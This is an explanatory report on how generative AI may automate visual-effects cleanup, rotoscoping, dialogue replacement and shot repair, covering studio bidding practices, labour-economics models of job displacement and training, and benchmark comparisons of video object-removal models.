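# Will generative AI automate visual-effects and post-production work? Cleanup, dialogue replacement and shot repair

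## What cleanup, dialogue replacement and shot repair involve

Post-production is the work on picture and sound that follows filming, including editing, visual effects, colour and mixing. Visual effects (VFX) are the changes and additions that artists make to filmed images by computer. Much of post-production is repair. Artists remove safety wires, cut actors out of their backgrounds and fix shots that would be expensive to film again, while sound editors repair or replace poorly recorded dialogue. Generative AI, software that produces new images, video or speech after training on many examples, can now do some of this work. How much it can do, and how that affects the people who do the work today, depends a good deal on the tasks involved.

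In an invented shot from a crime drama, an actor on a stunt wire jumps from a low roof and runs past a shop window while the camera pans with him. A crew member is reflected in the glass. The actor shouts a line as he lands, but traffic noise drowns out half of it. A shot is one continuous run of frames between two cuts, and this one lasts six seconds, or 144 frames at 24 frames a second. Effects artists call the original footage the plate.

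### The picture

The artists will have to rebuild parts of the wall and the window while keeping the actor in front of them, so somebody separates him from the background by rotoscoping, which means tracing a person or object through a shot frame by frame. This produces a matte, a black-and-white image that marks which pixels belong to the actor, with grey for soft edges. ScreenSkills' *Roto artist*, a careers profile from the British skills body for film and television, explains that the artist may need to trace only one frame if the camera is fixed, but traces the relevant areas of every frame if it moves. One frame might be enough for a building, but is unlikely to be enough for a running man.

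The Vancouver Film School (VFS) describes how an artist outlines a moving person. The artist first reduces the film grain so that edges hold still, then draws separate shapes for the torso, upper arm, forearm, fingers and clumps of hair, because a single outline would tear at the joints. Tracking software attaches the shapes to the moving image. The artist corrects them at chosen frames, lets the computer fill in the movement between those frames, and then corrects any errors. Fast limbs need blurred edges that match the blur in the footage. Too many control points make the edge jitter, and Creative Skillset's *Core Skills of VFX Repository*, a British teaching handbook from about 2016, puts consistency over time ahead of following every detail of the outline.

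The next step is cleanup, which means removing unwanted things from the shot and rebuilding what was behind them. The cleanup artist is also called a "prep artist" or "paint artist". In smaller companies, according to ScreenSkills' *Prep artist*, one person does both this and the rotoscoping. Where the wire crosses the brick wall, the artist looks for another frame that shows the same bricks without the wire, copies that patch and tracks it into place. If the camera travels rather than pans, near and far objects shift relative to each other, and the artist may have to project the patch onto a simple 3D model of the wall, seen through a virtual copy of the camera. Where the wire crosses the actor's jacket, the cloth folds differently in each frame and a patch may not hold, so the artist paints frame by frame.

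The reflection is harder to remove. Only the crew member's reflection is in the picture, and the artist has to take it out while keeping the reflected street, the shop interior behind the glass and the actor's own reflection as he runs past. Researchers use the term "object effects" for the shadows, reflections and ripples that an object leaves elsewhere in the picture. The wire may have one too, a thin shadow on the wall.

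The British occupational standard, ScreenSkills' *Clean up plates for compositing* (2024), requires artists to restore the grain to its original level after cleanup and to check that their work leaves no trace and stays consistent between frames. Creative Skillset warns that too much cleanup can leave soft patches, mismatched grain and "boiling", a flicker caused by brush strokes that differ slightly from one frame to the next.

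A compositor then combines plates, mattes and any computer-made elements into one finished image. The basic arithmetic is short. For each pixel,

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the colour of the foreground (the actor), B is the colour of the rebuilt background, and α is the value of the matte, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At the edge of the actor's hair α might be 0.3, so the pixel takes 30% of its colour from him and 70% from the new wall. If the matte is slightly too loose, a rim of the old background comes along with the hair. The compositor corrects such edges and matches colour, focus and grain until the layers look like one photograph.

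Suppose the editor now notices that this shot is cloudy while the neighbouring shots are sunny. Fixing that without refilming is shot repair, which covers changes to a shot's light, framing, background or continuity. A compositor working by hand uses the same skills, brightening the wall and one side of the actor through separate mattes and perhaps painting in a shadow. Creative Skillset says the ability to rescue shots this way is highly prized.

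These steps are easy to describe, but repetition and checking make them slow. As an illustration, if a third of the 144 frames need four minutes of hand correction each, one task takes a little over three hours before a supervisor reviews it. A slow head-turn against a plain wall would take much less time, and a crowd in the rain much more. A fault that nobody would notice in a still image can show up as shimmer when the frames run, so artists watch the shot, fix it and watch it again.

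### The sound

The spoiled line goes to a dialogue editor, who builds a continuous spoken performance from the production's recordings. VFS's *Dialogue Editor* describes the usual order of search. The editor starts with the recording in the picture edit, then tries another microphone from the same take, since one hidden in the actor's clothes may have caught less street noise than the one above him. After that, the editor searches other takes for the same words. A word from another take can remove the noise but hurt the performance, because the actor spoke with less energy or held a vowel longer. Noise-reduction software will lower the traffic noise, but heavy processing weakens consonants and leaves metallic or watery sounds. The editor lays room tone, the background sound of the location, under the joins so that the street noise doesn't cut out for half a second.

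If all this fails, the actor comes back to re-record the line in a studio, matching it to the picture. This is called automated dialogue replacement (ADR), though a person does the replacing. According to ScreenSkills' *ADR editor*, a short stretch of the scene plays over and over while the actor matches the original lip movements and character, usually with the director in the room. Directors also use ADR to change the script or to fill a gap left by a deleted scene.

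The ADR mixer runs the recording, and the hard part is making a line recorded in a quiet studio sound as if it was spoken on a street. Mix's *Dialog Replacement 101* includes interviews from the mid-2000s with three Hollywood ADR mixers, who tried to find out which microphones the crew had used on set. Doc Kane moved the actor or the microphone whenever the camera angle changed, so that the voice seemed to come from the right distance. Jeff Gomillion copied a piece of background sound from the original recording and looped it behind the new line. He estimated that a talkative feature film typically needed 30 or 40 replacement lines, down from hundreds in earlier days. The actor has to match the original performance in a booth months later, even if the character has just jumped off a roof.

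### How studios buy the work

Studios generally pay effects companies a fixed price for finished effects shots. Barkan explains in an article for the computer-graphics association SIGGRAPH that companies bid on the number of shots, with no allowance for the extra hours that changes may require. The bid then sets a time limit for each artist. In its job advert *Prep/Paint Artist*, Framestore, a large effects company, asks artists to finish paint tasks "within bid days", and senior staff to finish them in fewer. Under an earlier English apprenticeship standard from the Institute for Apprenticeships, junior artists were also expected to estimate how long tasks would take and to finish them in the time allowed.

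Accounts differ on whether the price changes when the director changes a shot. *Race to the Bottom of the Global Knowledge Economy* states that effects contracts never include a clause for cost overruns. This is probably too strong, since Govaere, in *VFX Has Grown Up. The Business Model Has Not*, describes change orders that in theory adjust the price when the scope changes. He complains that the theory assumes a stable manufacturing process, which filmmaking isn't. The Visual Effects Society (2013), the trade's professional body, had already listed fixed bids among the practices that made the industry's problems worse. Curtin (2018) also describes studios pressing suppliers for lower prices and threatening to take the work elsewhere in the world.

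Under a signed fixed-price contract, the effects company benefits from any hours a new tool saves. By the next round of bidding, its competitors have the tool too, so much of the saving probably passes to the studio as a lower price.

Effects companies in turn subcontract the most repetitive tasks, especially rotoscoping, to firms with cheaper labour. Many of these firms are in India, and VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry* identifies Mumbai as the world's largest effects hub by headcount. People also learn the trade by doing these tasks. Creative Skillset called expertise in rotoscoping the entry point into a compositing career, and VFS lists the progression as roto artist, cleanup, junior compositor, then compositor. So software that automates the most repetitive tasks also takes over the work that companies give to beginners.

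### Three generations of software

People now use "AI" for tools that work in very different ways, and artists often combine them with older software on a single shot.

With manual tools, the artist decides where every shape and patch goes, and the software saves labour between those decisions. The main example is tracking, in which the program follows a detail, such as a jacket button, from frame to frame and moves the artist's shape with it. The Institute for Apprenticeships already expected juniors to use tracking to speed up their rotoscoping, so work done "by hand" has involved a fair amount of automation for years.

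Machine-learning tools that label or separate pixels go further. Developers train a network on frames that already have good mattes so that it can predict mattes for new footage. Hogg (2026), in *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush*, profiled one such product, Batch, which makes mattes of people. It processes all the frames of a shot at once to keep the mattes steady. Its makers find where the models fail, rotoscope examples the old way, and train the models on them. Seth Ricart, the co-founder, said that customers use Batch on films whose budgets could never have covered rotoscoping throughout. If so, that use displaces nobody, but he is selling the product, and a buyer could also run it on shots that would otherwise go to a roto artist.

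Generative models create new pixels or speech. Inpainting fills a marked region of an image or video with new content that fits its surroundings. Voice conversion, one of several ways to replace a line of dialogue, turns one person's recorded speech into another person's voice while keeping the timing and delivery.

A matte separates an actor from the background, and it has a more or less right answer because the actor's edge is there in the frame to check against. Removing a reflection from a shop window can mean inventing what the reflection hid, because the camera may never have recorded it. The generated window can only be plausible, and it has to stay plausible in the next shot of the same shop.

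Most current video generators are video diffusion models, which make video by removing noise step by step from random data. Training begins with real clips. The software compresses each clip into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise:

noisy clip = √a × clean clip + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a runs from almost 1, where the clip is nearly clean, down to almost 0, where hardly anything but noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy clip and estimates the noise, and training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that estimate. After enough clips, at every level of noise, the network has absorbed a great deal about how brick, cloth and glass look and move, since it needs those regularities to tell picture from noise. (Some newer models estimate a direction from noise towards picture instead. The procedure is otherwise similar.)

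To make a new clip, the program starts from random numbers. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often tens of times. A decoder then turns the result into frames. A text description or a reference image guides the process. The network processes many frames together, which usually keeps a detail such as a brick in the same place from one frame to the next.

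For the shop window, the artist marks the reflection with a mask. The network then receives the surrounding pixels as an extra input at each step, so it generates the masked region to fit them. The result may still have the wrong grain, a lower resolution or slightly shifted colours. Someone has to composite the patch into the plate without changing any other pixels, and judge whether it reaches final pixel, the industry's term for imagery good enough to appear in the released film.

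### Tasks and jobs

Tracing the actor is one of many tasks in a junior artist's job. Skills England's *Junior visual effects*, the official standard for junior 2D artists, lists twelve duties, including making mattes, removing unwanted objects, assessing the client's brief, managing files and producing basic composites. Software that made perfect mattes would therefore automate one duty in twelve. However, the list does not show how many hours each duty takes. An employee of a rotoscoping subcontractor may trace mattes all day, which makes that task nearly the whole job.

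A job can also change while keeping its title. Gomillion recalled that fitting a newly recorded line to the picture once took 15 or 20 minutes at an editing bench, and that digital editing had cut this to a few seconds. ADR mixers kept working, and one of them, Charleen Richards-Steeves, found that sessions could even slow down because directors who could try things instantly kept asking to try more. We can't infer from three mixers who still had work how many others did, but their example shows that a job can survive a huge time saving on one of its tasks.

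Claims about automated tasks, changed jobs and lost jobs need different evidence. To show that a tool automates a task, someone has to run it on real shots, count the hours people still spend on the work, including masks, failed attempts and corrections, and have a supervisor accept or reject the results by the standard required for release. A seller's demonstration clip leaves out the hours and the failures.

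Evidence that the job has changed would come from records of how the same workers divide their time before and after a tool arrives, or from a shift in what employers ask of recruits. Training material offers little such evidence so far. *The Core Skills of VFX Handbook 2025* (Walker, 2025), the successor to the Creative Skillset handbook, still has the chapters on mattes and rig removal. Walker put off the chapter on machine learning and generative AI because very few people in the industry wanted to engage with it.

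Showing that software has eliminated jobs requires counts of workers or paid hours, by occupation and over time, and a way to separate the effect of software from other causes of changes in employment. A rotoscoping job that moves from London to Mumbai disappears from British figures but still exists. A studio that makes fewer films needs fewer mattes whatever software it uses. Total headcount can also hide the loss of junior jobs for a while if companies keep their compositors but stop hiring juniors. Two events happening at the same time is weak evidence that they are connected. Pennington reported that one big effects group neared collapse in the same week that a rival's AI division was valued at $1.43 billion, and he found it hard not to connect the two, but his article also describes an industry long notorious for very thin margins and last-minute demands from clients.

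## Economic theory: when faster tasks mean fewer jobs

If software halves the time it takes to rotoscope a shot, an effects company needs half as many rotoscoping hours to deliver the same film. But shots also get cheaper, so the director may ask for more of them, and the industry won't necessarily employ fewer people. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when the extra work makes up for the saved hours.

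### Displacement, demand and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms can give to people or machines. Automation has a displacement effect, since machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production leads customers to buy more, and firms then need more people for the tasks they haven't automated. They also describe a reinstatement effect, which counters displacement by creating new tasks that people do better than machines. In effects work, these might include drawing example mattes to train a model, or choosing between 20 generated versions of a shop window.

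New tasks have created a great deal of work in the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But that change took nearly eight decades, which is too slow to help a roto artist who loses work this year. Estimates of how quickly new tasks arrive also conflict. In Autor's data, the share of work in titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000, but a different catalogue of job titles shows a fall from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same years. New tasks do not reliably keep pace with lost ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower US employment growth partly to automation displacing workers faster and new tasks creating less work for them.

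### When cheaper products create jobs

Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) focuses on the productivity effect within a single industry. The number of workers an industry needs is the quantity customers buy divided by the quantity each worker makes. If each worker makes twice as much and the price halves, employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. Demand elasticity measures this response as the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Automation adds jobs in the industry if elasticity is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

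US cotton mills went through both phases. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. Bessen's rough estimate of the elasticity of demand is 2.13 for 1810 and 0.02 for 1995. It fell from 3.49 to 0.16 in steel and from 6.77 to 0.15 in cars over similarly long periods. He argues that people have many possible uses for a product but buy it only for those worth more than the price. When cloth is expensive, a price cut makes a second shirt or a pair of curtains worth buying. Once cloth is very cheap, few uses remain to be added, so further price cuts raise demand very little.

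So far, effects shots have followed a pattern more like early cotton's. Turney, in *The VFX industry is trapped in a downward spiral*, gives 63 effects shots for *Jurassic Park* in 1993, almost 500 for *Starship Troopers* in 1997, and over 2,000 for a typical recent blockbuster. Follows, in *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, counted credits on 7,905 films and found four times as many effects crew on the average film in 2018 as in 2000. Credits for optical effects, colour timing and handling film negative declined over that period, so some trades shrank while the industry grew. Credits are an imperfect count because studios cap how many names an effects company can submit. Budgets and audience tastes also changed, so we can't calculate an elasticity from these figures. A film in which almost every shot already contains effects has little room for more effects shots,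 although each one could become more elaborate.

### A small model

A simple model shows how employment in an industry and in one of its trades can move in opposite directions. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that everyone earns the same hourly wage. One task takes a share s of all hours, and AI saves a fraction a of the hours in that task, after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting its output. The hours needed for one shot then fall from 1 to 1 − s·a.

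If competition passes all the savings on, the price of a shot also falls to 1 − s·a of its old level. With a constant elasticity e, studios buy (1 − s·a)^(−e) times as many shots as before. Multiplying hours per shot by the number of shots gives, relative to the old level:

total hours = (1 − s·a)^(1 − e)

hours in the automated task = (1 − a) · (1 − s·a)^(−e)

As an illustration, let the task take 30% of all hours (s = 0.3) and let AI save 60% of them (a = 0.6). These are made-up values, not measurements. The price of a shot falls by 18%, and the results depend on the elasticity:

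| Demand elasticity (e) | Shots bought | Total hours | Hours in the automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.04 | 1.00 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry needs 10% more labour, but the automated task still loses almost half its hours. Hours in all the other tasks rise in line with the number of shots. Hours in the automated task hold steady only at an elasticity of about 4.6, when studios buy two and a half times as many shots. The threshold is high because studios buy finished shots, and a task that makes up a small part of the cost barely changes their price. Even if the tool saves very little time, hours in the task can grow only if the elasticity exceeds 1/s, where s is the task's share of the cost. In this example, 1/s is 3.3.

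A saving of 60% may be too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical productivity gains from general-purpose AI at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces. A 30% gain in output per hour saves only 23% of the hours, since 1/1.3 is 0.77. With a 23% saving and an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall to 0.96 and task hours to 0.80. But those studies cover many kinds of work, and a specialised matte tool could do much better or worse.

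The formulas also hold the amount of each task in a shot constant. If mattes become cheaper, compositors may use more of them per shot, and rotoscoping hours would then fall less.

A fall in task hours hurts some workers much more than others. In O'Reilly's *Visual Effects*, the producer Nancy St. John recalls that in the 1980s one person could rotoscope, model, animate, light and render a whole shot. She says companies later asked people to specialise in one task as the number of shots grew. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that such narrow jobs are the most exposed. Someone with 20 tasks still has 19 after one is automated. Employers also have more reason to pay for automating the last task in a job, because only then can they save the whole salary. When tracing is automated, a junior artist who traces, paints and composites can shift towards compositing,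 but someone who traces all day for a subcontractor has to find a different job.

### Why the last part of a shot matters

Even a perfect tool can't save more than the task's share of the work. If it eliminated the 30%, the shot would still need 70% of its old hours. The rest of the shot must also reach final pixel, because a studio won't pay for a film with a visible wire, even if the matte is flawless.

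The need to check AI's work is another limit. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which a person or machine must complete every step. AI can run several consecutive steps, and a person checks only the final result.

Suppose software makes a matte, removes a wire and relights a wall. Each step succeeds 80% of the time, an artist takes 20 minutes to check a result, and the software repeats any run that fails. If the artist checks after every step, checking takes 75 minutes on average. If the artist checks only after all three steps, the whole sequence succeeds about half the time, but checking takes an average of 39 minutes, or 23 minutes if each step is 95% reliable. Now suppose the middle step is a difficult reflection that the artist has to remove by hand. The artist must then check the matte before the removal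 and the relighting after it, which takes 50 minutes on average at 80% reliability. A manual step in the middle of a shot therefore reduces the time saved by automating the steps around it.

Demirer and colleagues found a pattern like this in data on business processes and American occupations. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, AI did less of the work in those where the suitable steps were scattered. They did not study effects shots, but their model would explain why a company might see little benefit from better tools for a while, then reorganise quickly once software can handle a long run of steps.

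The part that software can't do may also become more valuable. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans replies that this can produce a better job or fewer jobs, partly depending on demand. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb describe how the better job could come about. In their model, output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, and a worker relieved of one task spends more time on the others.

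For example, a compositor might divide eight hours equally between four tasks. If software takes over one of them, the compositor can spend a third more time on each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, the finished work improves overall as long as the software does its task at least 42% as well as the compositor did. But an effects supervisor would not accept a worse result on one task in exchange for better results on the others, because one shimmering edge is enough to reject a shot. So the compositor probably benefits only once the automated part is good enough for release on its own.

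### Budgets, profits and moving work

A fixed budget for effects implies that demand has an elasticity of exactly 1. Shots cost 18% less in the example, so the same money buys 22% more of them and total hours stay the same. Hours fall substantially if the studio instead has a fixed list of shots and keeps the savings. Executives expect AI to save money, and how they use the savings matters at least as much for employment as the amount saved. Netflix has said that productions would have dropped some of their AI-assisted shots without the tools, and shots like these add to demand.

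The director James Cameron wants to halve the cost of effects-heavy films by doubling the speed at which artists finish each shot. In No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half*, he says this is "not about laying off half the staff". If everyone works twice as fast, though, studios must order twice as many shots to keep the same staff busy. Cameron may be comparing his plan with a future in which studios stop making such films. In that case, the plan could preserve jobs even if orders less than doubled.

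The model also assumes that all savings reach the studio through lower prices. Competitive bidding makes this roughly right over time, and the effects supervisor Todd Sheridan Perry told Turney that companies keep lowering their bids to win work. But if the effects company or the software vendor keeps half the savings, the price falls by only 9%, and with an elasticity of 1.5 total hours drop to 0.94 instead of rising to 1.10. The elasticity needed to keep total hours steady rises from 1 to about 2.1. Some savings may lower neither the price nor the hours, because a studio paying a flat fee can use the freed time to ask for more revisions.

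Equal pay is a less realistic assumption, since effects companies already send much of their rotoscoping to countries with lower wages. If an hour of rotoscoping costs a quarter as much as an hour of other work, 30% of the hours account for only about 10% of the cost. Automating 60% of the rotoscoping hours then lowers the price of a shot by about 6%, rather than the 18% under equal pay. With an elasticity of 1.5, total hours fall to 90% of their original level, because automation removes many hours but lowers the price too little to create much new demand.

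These figures are global, and work moves between countries and cities for reasons unrelated to AI. Turney reports that generous rebates in Quebec pulled effects work from Vancouver to Montreal. If global hours rise by 10% while a city's share of them falls from 20% to 15%, the city still loses about 17% of its hours. An individual company can also adopt a tool early, underbid its rivals and hire more people while the industry shrinks. Its growth would be weak evidence about the elasticity of demand for effects as a whole.

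### Training the next compositors

In the model, companies can always hire more compositors at the going wage. But many compositors learned their trade on mattes and cleanup, so automating that work could reduce the supply of compositors that a growing industry would need. Their wages would then rise, and shots would lose some of their price advantage.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo start from the observation that juniors do menial work in exchange for training. Juniors do this useful work for low pay because teaching takes up an experienced person's time, and they usually can't afford to pay for it. The employer can't count on recovering the cost later either, since a rival may hire the junior once trained, a problem Garicano describes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. This risk seems especially large in visual effects, where many artists move to wherever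 the next project is. If software makes mattes for almost nothing, a junior who offers to make them has little to trade for training.

AI can also make training more worthwhile by raising what a fully trained artist can produce. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the outcome depends on the ratio of the value a trained expert produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. If the ratio is above about 2.718, training in the model is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For instance, if software alone does cleanup worth $20 an hour and a senior compositor using it produces $60, the ratio is 3. If the software improves to $30 while the compositor stays at $60, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds, although training might still pay.

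Automation may slow the spread of skills even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, so counting those jobs may not reveal the harm. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who learn by working alongside experts. When machines take over routine work, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices go to weaker experts instead. Output rises at once, but skills spread more slowly. Skills spread faster if the tools save so much supervision time that the best experts can take on more novices.

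Ide's basic model assumes that all routine work is equally good for learning, which is doubtful for rotoscoping. A junior who sits near a compositor sees why a loose matte fails. A worker at a subcontractor on another continent may get only a list of corrections. Companies that sent this work abroad years ago have already cut much of the link between tracing mattes and learning to composite, so automating the tracing would remove less training than it would have under the old career ladder.

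## Controlled tests of object removal

The hours that software saves on cleanup depend on how often an artist can keep its output. The most controlled evidence comes from computer-vision researchers at universities and technology companies, who film or render the same scene twice, once with an object and once without it. A model removes the object from the first version, and the researchers compare the result with the second. These tests don't measure artists' hours, but they show which repairs the models handle well.

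### How a model removes an object

Removing an object from a shot, such as a crew member reflected in a shop window, begins with a mask. The mask is a black-and-white video in which white marks the object. An artist can draw it, or a segmentation program can track the object after a few clicks.

An encoder then compresses the clip into a latent representation, the smaller grid of numbers that video diffusion models work on. The six systems described below all build on Wan, a family of openly available video generators. Wan's usual encoder gives the first frame its own time step and compresses each later group of four frames into one step, so 81 frames become 21 steps.

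To remove an object, the program stacks the grid of random numbers with the compressed footage and a shrunken copy of the mask. The network takes in this stack at every denoising step, typically 40 or 50 in total, so the footage guides the repair throughout.

Finally, the decoder redraws the entire frame, including areas that nobody wanted to change. A compositor would therefore paste only the repaired region back into the plate, through a soft-edged matte. The matte has to cover the object's shadow as well as the object, so someone must work out how far the model's useful changes extend. Test scores generally measure the decoder's full frames, before any pasting.

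### Why shadows and reflections stay behind

Older inpainting models receive a clip with a hole where the object was. If the object was a man walking along a sunny pavement, his shadow remains outside the hole. The clip no longer shows the man, and the model's task is to fill the hole and leave everything else alone, so it treats the shadow as part of the pavement. The training data made this worse. Developers often pasted a cut-out object onto an unrelated video and used the original video as the correct answer. A pasted object casts no shadow, so these examples didn't train the model to remove one.

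*ROSE* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) changed both the input and the training data. Its network receives the whole clip, including the man, together with the mask. The attention layers compare patches of the clip with one another, so they can connect the man with the dark shape that moves alongside him. For training, the researchers rendered 16,678 pairs of clips in Unreal Engine, a 3D game engine. They switched the object off in the second clip of each pair, which also removed its effects. The pairs cover five kinds of effects: shadows, reflections on surfaces such as water, mirror images, light from lamps and similar objects, and the view through translucent objects. Subtracting one clip from the other gives a map of the pixels the object affected, and an extra part of the network learns to predict this map.

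The researchers measured accuracy with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the output and the correct picture, with brightness running from 0 to 255. If every pixel is wrong by 10 levels, MSE is 100 and PSNR is 28.1 dB. A higher PSNR is better, and each 6 dB increase halves the typical error.

On the 60 rendered test clips in ROSE-Bench, giving the network the whole clip instead of a clip with a hole raised the average score from 27.3 to 30.8 dB. Scores on mirror clips rose the most, from 22.6 to 28.5 dB. Training on deliberately inaccurate masks then lowered the average to 29.9 dB, because the test masks were perfect, and having the network predict the affected pixels raised it to 31.1 dB.

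The finished model did much better on shadows (33.8 dB) than on reflections (27.7 dB). Its reflection score was barely above that of ProPainter, a 2023 program that follows motion between frames and copies visible background into the hole, much as a cleanup artist does. ProPainter scored higher, 32.8 dB to 31.3 dB, on real clips into which the researchers had pasted an object without shadows, reflections or other effects. Copying real pixels still seems to work well when the camera recorded the missing background at another moment.

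### Later designs

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *EffectErase* that the objects in ROSE's training data mostly stay still while the camera moves. In March 2026 they published 60,000 pairs of clips, about 145 hours of video. They rendered some of these and filmed the rest in 293 real scenes, using tripods and an app that locked focus and exposure between the two takes. They also trained one network both to remove objects and to insert them, because the two tasks change the same pixels. For example, the network has to draw a person's shadow when it inserts the person and erase the same shadow when it removes them. An extra training penalty pushes the network's attention, in both tasks, towards the region where the two clips differ. On VOR-Eval, a set of 43 test pairs, this penalty added 0.6 dB. A module that relates the object's appearance to the areas it affects added another 2.1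 dB.

*From Ideal to Real* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests object removal with flawed masks. Because the encoder compresses four frames into one step, many programs keep the mask from only one of the four. If a stunt performer moves a long way in the other three, the mask misses him and part of him stays in the picture. The researchers' system, SVOR, merges the four masks to cover every position. They also trained it on masks with ragged edges and missing frames, and gave double weight to errors in shadows and reflections. The double weighting added only 0.3 dB on ROSE-Bench, while early training on 49,000 videos of empty backgrounds added 2.8 dB. Deleting half the mask frames from 50 real clips still lowered the score of a version without the early training from 30.0 to 27.4 dB.

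In *From Understanding to Erasing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the image-recognition network DINOv2 linked objects to their shadows and reflections more cleanly than the video generator did. They trained the generator to imitate those links and called the result UnderEraser.

A higher benchmark score does not always mean better object removal. In *DualEraser*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that longer training raised one network's ROSE-Bench score from 30.4 to 32.9 dB, but two removal experts accepted fewer of its results on real internet clips, 43% instead of 50%. The researchers think the network had become better at copying the background exactly but worse at recognising what to remove. They therefore split the work between two networks. One handles the early, noisy steps, which largely determine what disappears, and they stopped its training sooner. The other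 handles the later steps and trained for longer on pairs whose backgrounds match exactly. A language model that can process video also describes the effects to remove, such as smoke, and how the scene should look afterwards.

*EffectLearner* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, August 2026) connected such a language model directly to the video generator. The language model analyses a clip in which the object is highlighted and passes its analysis on as numbers instead of text. The researchers also rendered 11,048 training pairs with harder effects such as wakes, splashes and dust. On 33 test clips with complex effects, EffectLearner scored 29.5 dB, against 27.7 dB without the language model and 26.0 dB for ROSE. The test clips resemble EffectLearner's training data more than ROSE's, which gives EffectLearner an advantage.

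### Scores on shared tests

Liu and colleagues ran 13 rival systems using their published code. The table gives PSNR in decibels for some of them, next to the score each development team reported for its own system. CAMERA-Bench consists of 40 pairs that Liu and colleagues filmed, while VOR-Eval mixes filmed and rendered pairs. The last column shows how 50 people rated results on internet clips that have no correct version to compare against.

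| System | ROSE-Bench, developers' score | ROSE-Bench, Liu and colleagues | CAMERA-Bench | VOR-Eval | Viewers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter | – | 25.3 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| ROSE | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 2.7 |
| EffectErase | 32.2 | 26.9 | 27.2 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| SVOR | 31.5 | 31.9 | 27.2 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| UnderEraser | 32.3 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| DualEraser | 33.3 | – | – | – | – |
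| EffectLearner | 29.0 | – | – | – | – |

Another team reproduced the scores for ROSE and SVOR, but not the score for EffectErase. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also measured about 27 dB for EffectErase, 5 dB below its developers' figure, so the typical error was about 1.8 times as large. The text prompt might be part of the reason, since Chen and colleagues found that switching EffectErase to their own style of prompt lowered its score by 6 dB.

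ROSE-Bench also favours systems trained on ROSE's rendered pairs (SVOR, UnderEraser and DualEraser, but not EffectErase). The differences between systems are much smaller on filmed clips. UnderEraser beats ProPainter by 7.0 dB on ROSE-Bench but by only 2.7 dB on CAMERA-Bench. Much of the progress on rendered scenes has therefore not yet carried over to camera footage.

The low scores on VOR-Eval come partly from the reference videos, because leaves move and the light changes between two takes of a real scene. Chen and colleagues compared a corner of the frame in 500 filmed training pairs from the same dataset and found an average difference of 11.5 brightness levels. With that much mismatch across a whole clip, even a perfect removal would score no more than about 27 dB.

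### What the measures miss

PSNR averages error over the whole frame, so it can hide a small, conspicuous fault. If a leftover reflection covers 5% of an otherwise perfect picture and is wrong by 40 levels, the score is 29.1 dB. A picture that is 9 levels too bright everywhere scores practically the same, although a compositor could correct it in seconds. Liu and colleagues therefore added a score for only the affected pixels outside the mask. On ROSE-Bench, ProPainter scored 25.3 dB on the whole frame and 17.0 dB on those pixels, while UnderEraser scored 32.3 and 27.1 dB. UnderEraser's typical error in the shadows and reflections was thus about 11 levels.

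The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures and multiplies scores for how closely they match in average brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1. SSIM reflects blur and broken edges better than PSNR does, but researchers normally average it over individual frames, so it can miss flicker. Some papers also report FVD, which compares the statistics of whole videos and is better when lower. FVD scores depend heavily on the set-up. For ROSE on ROSE-Bench, Fu and colleagues reported an FVD of 72 and Wu and colleagues reported 804.

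Most real footage has no correct version to compare with, so ReMOVE compares the filled region with the background around it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it hardly distinguished good systems from mediocre ones. On ROSE-Bench, SVOR scored 0.908 and an older program, FuseFormer, scored 0.906, although SVOR's PSNR was almost 6 dB higher. A smooth, plausible fill can score well even if it is wrong, and a shadow left outside the mask counts as background.

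Language models that can process images can also score such clips. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o single frames, which can't reveal flicker. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen-VL only the first frame of each result. Qwen-VL gave VACE, a general video editor, 8.2 out of 10, while 20 volunteers gave VACE an average of 1.5 and EffectErase 7.2. The researchers had written in the prompt that most results should score between 4 and 7, yet every system averaged more than 8. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini-3 for separate scores for removal and smooth motion. The two averages differed by less than 0.01 for every system, so Gemini-3 probably wasn't judging motion separately.

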